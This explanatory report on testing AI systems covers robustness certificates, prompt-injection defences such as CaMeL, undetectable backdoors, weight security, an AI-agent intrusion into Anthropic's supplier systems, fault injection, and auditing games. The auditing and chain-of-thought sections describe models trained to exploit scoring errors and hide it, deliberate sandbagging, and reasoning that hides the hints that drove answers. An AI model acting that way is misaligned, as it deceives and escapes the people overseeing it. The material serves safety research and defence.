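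The assessor can't know p exactly and has to estimate it from the copies. If all 10,000 copies agree, the assessor can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.9997, which for σ = 0.5 limits the certified radius to about 1.7 even if the true p is higher. More noise can extend the radius, but it also blurs the differences between patients and makes the answers less accurate. The proof covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the assistant wrongly puts a heart attack in level 5, a certificate means that it will stay in level 5 after small changes.

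Such guarantees carry over poorly to language models because the distance between two texts doesn't reliably measure how much their meanings differ. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" in a medical note reverses the meaning, while a nurse could reword the whole note without changing its meaning. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small, since the sender of an email to an AI agent chooses every word. A classifier's outputs can be combined by majority vote because it has only a few labels, but a language model's long answers rarely match word for word. Researchers have built guarantees for text, but each covers only a stated kind of edit, such as adding a limited number of words.

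### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Engineers can get a different kind of guarantee by assuming that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and limiting what a deceived model can do. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that outsiders have written there as if its user had given them. Researchers call this prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system in which untrusted text can't change the actions that the agent may take.

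Suppose a doctor asks an agent to send a patient's test results to the patient's family doctor. In CaMeL, one language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the results, looks up the family doctor's address in the hospital's directory, and sends the message. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts what the program needs, but it has no access to tools such as email. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action. The policy might allow medical results to go only to addresses from the directory. If a document contains an instruction to send the results elsewhere, the program has no step that would carry it out. The interpreter would also block the message if the address came from a document instead of the directory.

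With this design, an assessor checks the interpreter and its policies, which don't vary from one answer to the next, instead of estimating how often a model resists deception. The result depends on correct policies, which someone has to write for each use. The guarantee also covers only actions, so a deceptive document could still lead the second model to extract a false blood count, which the agent would then send to the correct doctor.

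The agent completes fewer tasks with this guarantee. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77% with the guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some of this loss is inherent in the design. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the model can't write the program because the design doesn't let it read the email first.

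*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents, where an outsider's text can pass from one agent to the next. It describes the resulting loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Other researchers have worked on tracking information as it moves through an agent, or on giving the agent narrower permissions for each task. A company can start narrowing permissions without a new architecture by removing those the agent doesn't use, and an assessor can check that it has done so.

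### Backdoors that no test can find

The methods so far assume that whoever built the model was honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter the model's decision. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications that guarantees a loan.

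Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one. The trainer can use the key to change any input slightly and get the opposite answer. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

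The theorem has two versions, depending on how much the assessor can see. If the assessor can only submit inputs and read the answers, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any model. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the key. Under that assumption, the assessor can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so a larger test set wouldn't help.

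The other version also gives the assessor the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer could still hide a backdoor in two simple types of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that start the training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that some modern encryption also relies on. The theorem does not show that a trainer could hide a backdoor in a large language model from an assessor who has its weights.

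The theorem also limits what an assessor can certify about robustness, because it implies that a model may pass every efficient test even though a slight change to any input could make the model fail. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise whenever the model runs, partly avoids this problem because the noise can mask a small change. But the user has to know how large the change might be, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan a larger one. More training isn't a reliable fix either, because backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

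A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), narrows the threat from attackers who influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A backdoor installed this way works only if the training process learns the rule that separates triggering inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the same rule by repeating the process. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

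Kaneko's result is reassuring about attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data, but the defender needs examples of triggering inputs, and a careful attacker would make those scarce. It also doesn't cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. A buyer therefore needs to know who could change the data, the weights or the randomness during development, which no test of the finished model can establish.

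Verification therefore has to rely on records of where the model and its data came from, rather than on testing. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. The trainer would then prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take far more computing than the training alone. They also require the client to specify the procedure, which a hospital buying expertise can't do.

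ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, already requires simpler records. Developers must document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. If someone later reports that a website's data was poisoned, the developer can check whether the model learned from it. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital can use it to confirm that it received the file the developer released, but not that the file was clean. A dishonest developer could falsify the other records, so they are most reliable when someone else holds a copy.

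### Protecting the weights and the organisation

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and study it at leisure for weaknesses. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues grade protection by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. The operation sizes in the table are rough guides from the report.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
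|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

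The scale makes a claim such as "our weights are secure" precise enough to check, because it specifies the attacker. An assessor can test the lower levels by hiring people to carry out an attack of the specified size. Nobody will spend a billion dollars on a test, so claims about level 5 have to rest on inspecting the defences: how many people can reach the weights, how many connections lead out of the building, and whether one dishonest employee acting alone could copy the weights. The size of an attack is also based partly on the number of human attackers, but AI agents now let a small team do work that used to need a larger one.

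Cybersecurity standards cover the organisation more broadly. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Its national members had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard sets out 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models. Among other things, developers and operators must analyse threats, give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and have its security tested before release. The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, so two companies can meet it with evidence of very different strength. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk after these controls are in place.

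The American counterpart, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596, 2025), is still a preliminary draft. It applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026. In mid-November the project's web page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments. Companies can use the draft as a checklist, but they can't yet show that they meet a final version.

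### The intrusion at Anthropic

An intrusion in October 2026 showed how much a security test's results depend on which systems it covers. Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales and personnel. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

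Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, although the systems held some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

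The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means. In its draft report, Cathedral describes it as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Washington Post*. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

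The figure of 12 hours may understate the total effort. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then turned to the suppliers' products. If so, Anthropic's own software withstood the attack and the suppliers' software did not, so a penetration test limited to Anthropic's own software could have found nothing in the same week that the agents were reading Anthropic's internal messages.

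The intrusion is weaker evidence about the security of the weights. The agents did not reach them, but they worked for days rather than months, and Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed. A criminal group or a state agency would have no reason to limit its access.

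## Resilience: testing how a system fails and recovers

Defences sometimes fail, and systems also break without any attacker. A resilient system keeps its essential service running through a disruption, degrades safely if it can't keep everything going, and returns to normal afterwards. For the hospital, the essential service is that a nurse always knows which patients can't wait. The assistant's scores help with this, but the department could manage without them for an hour.

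Robustness means that a disturbance barely changes the output, as when a slightly wrong pulse reading leaves the patient's level the same. Resilience is about what happens after a disturbance has changed the output, or after an attacker has got past the system's security.

Suppose an AI assistant has run for five years without stopping, but the engineer who installed it has left and nobody else knows how to restart it. It has been robust so far, but it isn't resilient, because its first failure would be permanent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another n. On that basis alone, the assistant has about an even chance of failing within the next five years.

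Now suppose a different assistant crashes every hour but returns five seconds later with the list intact. It is unreliable but resilient enough for a waiting room, where a five-second interruption makes no difference. In a car on a freeway, the same interruption could kill someone. A resilience claim must therefore include the longest interruption people can tolerate.

### Injecting a fault

Engineers cause failures on purpose, which they call fault injection, because waiting for real ones would be slow and dangerous. The assessor first records normal performance over several periods, because results vary even when nothing is wrong, then chooses a fault and writes down what should happen. The table gives four examples for the hospital.

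| Fault | How the assessor injects it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data feed | Disconnect the record system. | The assistant warns the nurses within one minute and shows the list in the order they set by hand. |
| Failed tool | Make the lookup of a patient's medicines return an error. | The assistant ranks the patient without it and marks the level as provisional. |
| Bad model update | Install a version with two urgency levels swapped in a test copy. | A check on known cases blocks the version before any nurse sees it. |
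| Shifted inputs | Raise every oxygen reading by three points. | A comparison with hand-held meters reveals the error the same day. |

How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between permanent faults, which last until somebody repairs them, transient faults, which clear by themselves, and intermittent faults, which come and go. Retrying is a good response to a transient fault but useless against a permanent one, so a system may handle one well and the other badly.

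Engineers often inject the fault by putting a small program between the system and its data source. The program normally passes everything through, but on command it delays, drops or alters an answer. Iannillo and colleagues also ran their program without injecting faults, to check that it didn't disturb the agents by itself.

Finally, the assessor measures how far service fell, how long people took to notice, and how long the system took to return to normal. Suppose an engineer cuts the link to the record system at 10:00. The warning appears within a minute, but the nurse doesn't see it until 10:04 and finishes sorting the list by hand at 10:10. The link returns at 10:40, and full ranking resumes at 11:05. The warning and the return to full ranking are both within the hospital's limits, but if two patients who arrived during the disruption are recorded only on paper, the system has failed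 the test, because the claim also requires that no patient go missing.

Testing recovery from a known fault takes far fewer trials than testing for a rare harm, because the assessor can cause the fault at will. If the system recovers from all 30 disconnections in a test under varied conditions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that recovery fails less than 10% of the time.

### Availability and lost service

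Availability is the share of time that a system is working:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) here means the average working time from one repair to the next failure, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. An assistant with an MTBF of one hour and an MTTR of five seconds has an availability of 3,600/3,605, or 99.86%, and is down for about two minutes a day. Nobody can estimate the future availability of an assistant that has never stopped, because nobody has timed a repair.

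Two systems with the same availability can have very different interruptions. A system that is available 99.9% of the time could be down for 86 seconds every day, which nurses might hardly notice, or for nearly nine hours once a year, for which the hospital would need extra staff.

Availability also counts a system as either working or broken. To include partial failures, an assessor can draw normal and actual performance over time and measure the area between the two lines. If service falls to 40% of normal and recovers steadily over six hours, the area is a triangle:

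lost service = ½ × 0.6 × 6 hours = 1.8 hours of full service

A complete outage of 1 hour 48 minutes would lose the same amount of service, but it might do more harm, because at 40% of normal service the nurses might still see every urgent patient on time. The measured loss also depends on how performance is defined. If the assistant keeps ranking patients at full speed but assigns the wrong levels, a measure based on speed shows no loss.

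*MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025) applies these measures to groups of AI agents, which can keep running after their reasoning has gone wrong. It divides recovery time into detecting the fault, deciding what to do and doing it. In 200 test runs, the median recovery took 6.21 seconds, and the agents worked for an average of 6.73 seconds between faults. The paper reports that correction took about 8% of runtime, but the availability formula gives 48%. The tests used simulated delays, so the results don't show how fast real agents recover.

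### Drills and manual work

Recovery often depends on people, so testing the software alone isn't enough. tianpan.co's *Game Days for Agents* (2026) describes a drill in which a team degrades a system at a scheduled time and responds through its real incident process, with the usual staff and screens.

In the hospital, an engineer might switch off the assistant for an hour on a quiet morning, with an extra senior nurse ready to stop the drill if patients wait too long. The other nurses rank patients on paper. Those who have relied on the assistant for a year may be slow at this, and new staff may never have done it. Staff may also find that the blank forms are stored on the record system, where nobody can print them during an outage. The drill should continue until the assistant is back on and staff have entered every patient recorded on paper.

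The cloud provider Amazon Web Services recommends in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* that teams inject faults into agents at least monthly, and that they set limits beforehand on how far service may fall and how long recovery may take. Otherwise a team could decide afterward that whatever happened was acceptable. Once a month is a rule of thumb, and a department with high staff turnover may need more frequent drills.

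### Monitoring drift

Sometimes nothing breaks, but the patients or instruments gradually become less like those in the training records. Engineers call this drift. One statistic for detecting it is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital divides patients into bands, for example by age, and compares each band's current share, a, with its share in the training records, e:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

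Suppose 50% of the patients in the training records were under 40, 30% were between 40 and 70, and 20% were older. After a nursing home opens nearby, the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. The three terms are about 0.054, 0 and 0.084, so the PSI is about 0.14. By a common convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This value falls between the two, so the hospital should look more closely. These thresholds ignore sample size. With ten bands and only 50 recent patients, chance alone often produces a PSI near 0.2.

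The PSI alone can't show whether the assistant is still accurate. If the PSI is high because patients are older, the assistant may still rank them well. If a new illness is dangerous but leaves the usual readings normal, the assistant could make serious errors while the PSI hardly changes. The hospital therefore also needs senior doctors to review a sample of recent cases.

### Experiments with AI agents

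AI agents rely on outside tools, such as search engines and booking systems, and researchers have begun to test what happens when those tools fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 simulated tasks, including managing files and booking travel. Kraishan planned one fault in four-fifths of the trials: a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed setting, or returned a plausible but wrong value.

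Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when the value was wrong but looked normal. Some of those reactions may have been false alarms, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked correctly. Kraishan told two of the models to check every result, but this made no measurable difference.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of each task with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool reduced the match rate to 39.9%, while the other three faults left it near 60%, which is within normal variation. Without the comparison between fault-free runs, all four faults would have seemed to do serious damage. But the measure covers only what the agent changed, so it misses cases in which an agent reads a wrong value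 and passes it on to the user.

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar gap between obvious and hidden faults. Across five agent configurations, the average score was between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 for each type of outright tool failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned poor data.

Iannillo and colleagues tried to make the mix of faults realistic by basing it on 57,240 online discussions among developers of agent tools. They ran 25 tasks on two open models and three agent frameworks, for 1,350 runs in total. With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but agents still finished 88–97% of their runs, so an operator who counted only finished tasks would have missed most of the damage. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no more of its normal score, proportionally, than the one with 20 billion. The experiment provides little evidence about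 recovery from temporary faults, because only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

The layout of a group of agents can greatly affect how well it copes with faults. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested groups in more than 29,000 runs in which messages between agents arrived late, incomplete, corrupted or not at all. Groups with a flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for a chain of agents and 3.2% for a group under a supervisor. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults in the final handover of evidence, where the flat layout had a second route for the same evidence. Of the fully recorded failures, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the figure was 76.2% for those involving incomplete messages.

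An earlier experiment produced a different ranking of the layouts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each group produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains. The hierarchical groups probably did best because a senior agent could compare several answers to the same question. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, the supervisor depended on one worker's message. Both results suggest that having a second source of information matters more than the type of layout.

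*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that asking agents to reflect on their mistakes did not by itself make recovery reliable. It proposes a monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools actually returned. Training agents on injected errors looks more promising. In PALADIN, an experiment that Kraishan cites, it raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%.

This evidence is thinner than the evidence for safety and security. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) claims to be the first systematic use of such methods to evaluate language-model agents. *ResMAS* (2026) says that earlier research on groups of agents concentrated on attacks and overlooked ordinary errors. By comparison, security researchers have been attacking machine-learning models for more than a decade, and safety assessors can use records such as Waymo's hundreds of millions of driverless miles. The experiments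 by Kraishan, Iannillo, Zhou and Huang used benchmark tasks and mostly small or older models, so the exact rates they measured may not apply to the strongest current models. They also left out the staff who would have to notice a failure and take over.

### Two real failures

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to Windows computers that ran its software. Developers distribute updates to AI models in much the same way. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one rule used a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing value and crashed the computer.

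An automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was built on the false assumption that the program reading the file would supply 21 inputs. Nobody had tested the file in that program. CrowdStrike's software releases had passed stress tests with fault injection, but those tests took place before this file existed.

The CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $5 billion or more in damage (Shaw, 2026, *Correctness, confidence, and context*). CrowdStrike found the flaw and distributed a repair within hours, but the disruption lasted for days because people had to restart many of the computers by hand. The speed of the file repair was therefore a poor guide to how long the service would take to recover.

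CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group of computers before the rest. This limits the damage from a fault even if nobody predicted it. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, and somebody had stopped it there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 and a separate incident had involved highway patrol cars. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction closures despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May.

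Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept its city service running. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that freeway testing would continue with trained specialists. This was a form of safe degradation for the company as a whole, because most of the service continued while the riskiest part stopped. The cars that drove into the closure had not degraded safely, since they should have stopped before reaching it.

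The return to normal after May had also been premature. A system hasn't recovered if the same failure can still happen after a fix, so an assessor should inject the original fault again, with variations, before declaring the system back to normal. Similarly, the DMV will keep its restriction in place until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

Fault injection, like hazard analysis, can cover only what assessors think of. But they can often test recovery without knowing what caused the failure. Nurses who take over from the assistant do the same work whether a burst pipe, a bad update or an attacker stopped it. For this reason, tianpan.co recommends rehearsing the response instead of reproducing every possible failure.

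Zhou and colleagues report results that partly support this approach. They found that lost data, irregular delays and broken connections could all cause the same symptom for an agent, a timeout. An assessor can therefore cover many causes by testing a few symptoms, such as a missing, late or wrong answer.

This works less well when nobody notices the failure. If the assistant keeps producing plausible but wrong levels, the nurses have no reason to switch to paper, however often they have practised. The assessor should therefore set up a simulation that can't harm patients, inject wrong answers without warning the staff, and measure how long the staff take to notice.

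The hospital can also add a simple safeguard that doesn't depend on the assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler ones that engineers can check more thoroughly. For instance, a fixed rule could put every patient with an oxygen level below 90% at the top of the list, whatever the assistant's score. The rule would still work after many kinds of unforeseen failure in the model, but not if the oxygen meter read too high, because the rule and the assistant would both rely on that reading.

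## Interpretability: testing whether explanations are true and usable

Suppose the hospital's assistant puts a patient in level 2 and displays "oxygen 88%" as its main reason. In NIST's terms, the output is interpretable to the nurse if they know how urgent level 2 is and why this patient belongs there. Explainability requires an account of how the model produced the output, which would trace the score back to the readings that raised it. The developer's published list of training records and error rates provides transparency, but it describes the product rather than this decision. Even if the developer published every weight in the model, the nurse would still not know why this patient was in level 2.

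An assessor can test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove the output, and whether it is useful, meaning that people do a stated task better with it than without it. A faithful explanation can be too complicated to help anyone, but a short, convincing explanation that is false is worse, because users will probably act on it.

### Changing what the explanation names

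The basic test of faithfulness is an experiment. The assessor changes the thing that the explanation names, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Suppose the patient with low oxygen has an urgency score of 0.80. The assessor replaces one reading at a time with a normal value and runs the model again, with these invented results:

| Reading | Patient's value | Normal value | Score after the change |
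|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen level | 88% | 97% | 0.45 |
| Pulse | 118 | 75 | 0.68 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 36.8 °C | 0.74 |
| Upper blood pressure | 105 | 120 | 0.77 |

Replacing the oxygen reading lowers the score most, so the displayed reason passes the test. If the screen had given the pulse as the reason, the explanation would have failed, even though a nurse might have found it just as plausible.

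The assessor then repeats this for a random sample of patients. The hospital claimed that the displayed reason is right in at least 95 of 100 cases. If the displayed reason passes in all 60 sampled cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 5% of the time. A screen that picked one of the four readings at random would be right in about a quarter of cases, so a pass rate of 40% would be poor even though it beats chance.

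A control with a randomised model catches a different fault, where explanations do not depend on what the model learned. The assessor replaces the trained weights with random numbers and runs the same explanation method on the same patients. The randomised model has learned nothing about illness, so its explanations should differ from the trained model's. If both sets point to oxygen for the same patients, the method is probably reacting to the readings, for instance by highlighting whichever is furthest from normal. A method can pass this control and still give wrong explanations.

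Results also depend on how the assessor alters the input, and different versions of the test can disagree about the same explanation, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of such methods. A patient in shock often has both a fast pulse and low blood pressure. If the model can recognise the danger from either reading, replacing one may not change the score, even though the two together drove it. Replacing readings in pairs would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Replacement can also create an implausible patient, such as one with a perfect oxygen reading whose notes describe blue lips, and the model's response to that patient is a poor guide to its behaviour with real ones.

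With language models, the assessor edits the text of the request. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates this. It collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of requests, picks out unexpected behaviour, and has an AI agent try 5 to 15 edits to find the cause. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B described a short program wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the program returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the range at 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", which misleadingly suggest a range. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

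An investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2, so running thousands is affordable. It shows which parts of the input matter, but not what happens inside the model. The agent's written explanation may also be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

### Asking people to predict the model

A common test of usefulness asks people to predict what the model will do. They see an input, the model's answer and a changed version of the input, and they predict the new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The result is a difference:

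gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Participants have to predict the model's answer even when they think it is wrong. Otherwise an experienced nurse could score well by knowing medicine, without understanding the model. If the same people answer before and after seeing an explanation, part of their improvement may come from the second look, so a careful assessor adds a group that answers twice without seeing the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a harder task in which users change one attribute of a case so that the AI's prediction changes.

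Hong and Roth (2026) ran the prediction test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes/no general-knowledge questions and explanations that language models had written for their own answers. The explanations helped both people and AI judges make better predictions. On average, a weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger judge already predicted well without help. The gain also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. A developer could therefore report a larger gain for the same explanations by choosing weak judges and favourable questions.

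Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations are more useful. They simulated an AI that sorted curves into two classes, so they knew which part of each curve determined its class. They showed 200 people the curves with a highlighted region that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Raising a faithfulness score by a few points may therefore not help users.

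Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey is least informative when explanations contain errors, which is when the assessor most needs it.

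The nurse must decide when to overrule the assistant, and predicting well doesn't guarantee good decisions. The hospital could give two groups of nurses the same simulated patients, include some wrong levels, and display the reasons to only one group. It would then need to count both how many wrong levels each group corrected and how many right ones it overruled. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance.

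### Auditing games

The tests above start from a known behaviour. Developers also want to find unknown flaws, but it is hard to measure how well a search worked without knowing what there was to find. In an auditing game, researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to look for it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring used in training and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that such access helps, but only one team lacked it, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

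That game had only one model, which was flawed, so it could not show how often investigators would wrongly flag a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave investigators five models, three of them harmless and two that performed worse than they could on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly and had flagged all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

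AuditBench made such games repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used four combinations of training methods to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country's interests, in 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the target model to continue.

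Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity performed worse than the best tools that used only its inputs and outputs. The internal tools helped with some models, but they lowered the agent's success rate by nearly four percentage points on average for the models trained most effectively not to confess. In one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can label, and in 15 with the best input-and-output tools.

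The agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An assessor should therefore test a tool together with the investigator who will use it.

The 58.0% figure also overstates how well the agent would do in real audits. The agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to match. Every model also had a planted behaviour to find, whereas auditors of a real model don't know in advance whether there is anything to find.

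### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues note, however, that a flaw opponents designed to escape detection may be harder to find than one that arose by accident. The success rate in a game is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate for natural flaws.

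Karvonen and colleagues directly tested whether tools that had helped investigators in earlier games with planted behaviour also help predict natural behaviour. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to the request, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the target model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three such tools, which read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, in tests with two target models and predictors from three companies.

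The researchers' explanation is that a planted behaviour often appears in the internal activity as a concept that is out of place because nothing in the conversation mentions it, while the cause of a natural behaviour, such as the names "max" and "min", is usually already in the conversation. The tools tended to show both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For one tool, a judge found the causal link stated explicitly in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

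The test used questions that anyone can answer by running the edit. Developers mostly want such tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. Failing on the easier questions doesn't prove that the tools would fail on the harder ones, but it removes a reason for confidence, and Karvonen and colleagues call it a bad sign. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests, which also came from inspecting internal activity.

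Success in an auditing game is therefore a reason to try a method on natural flaws, but it doesn't justify concluding that a real model has no such flaws when the method finds none. Finding a flaw in a real model is much stronger evidence, provided the assessor confirms the flaw by experiment, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the renamed inputs.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An assessor can read it without special tools, and it often contains more than the answer does. But the model generates this text in the same way as any other, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that influenced the answer.

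Researchers test this with hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint probably made the difference there, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the hint / cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer

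Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%.

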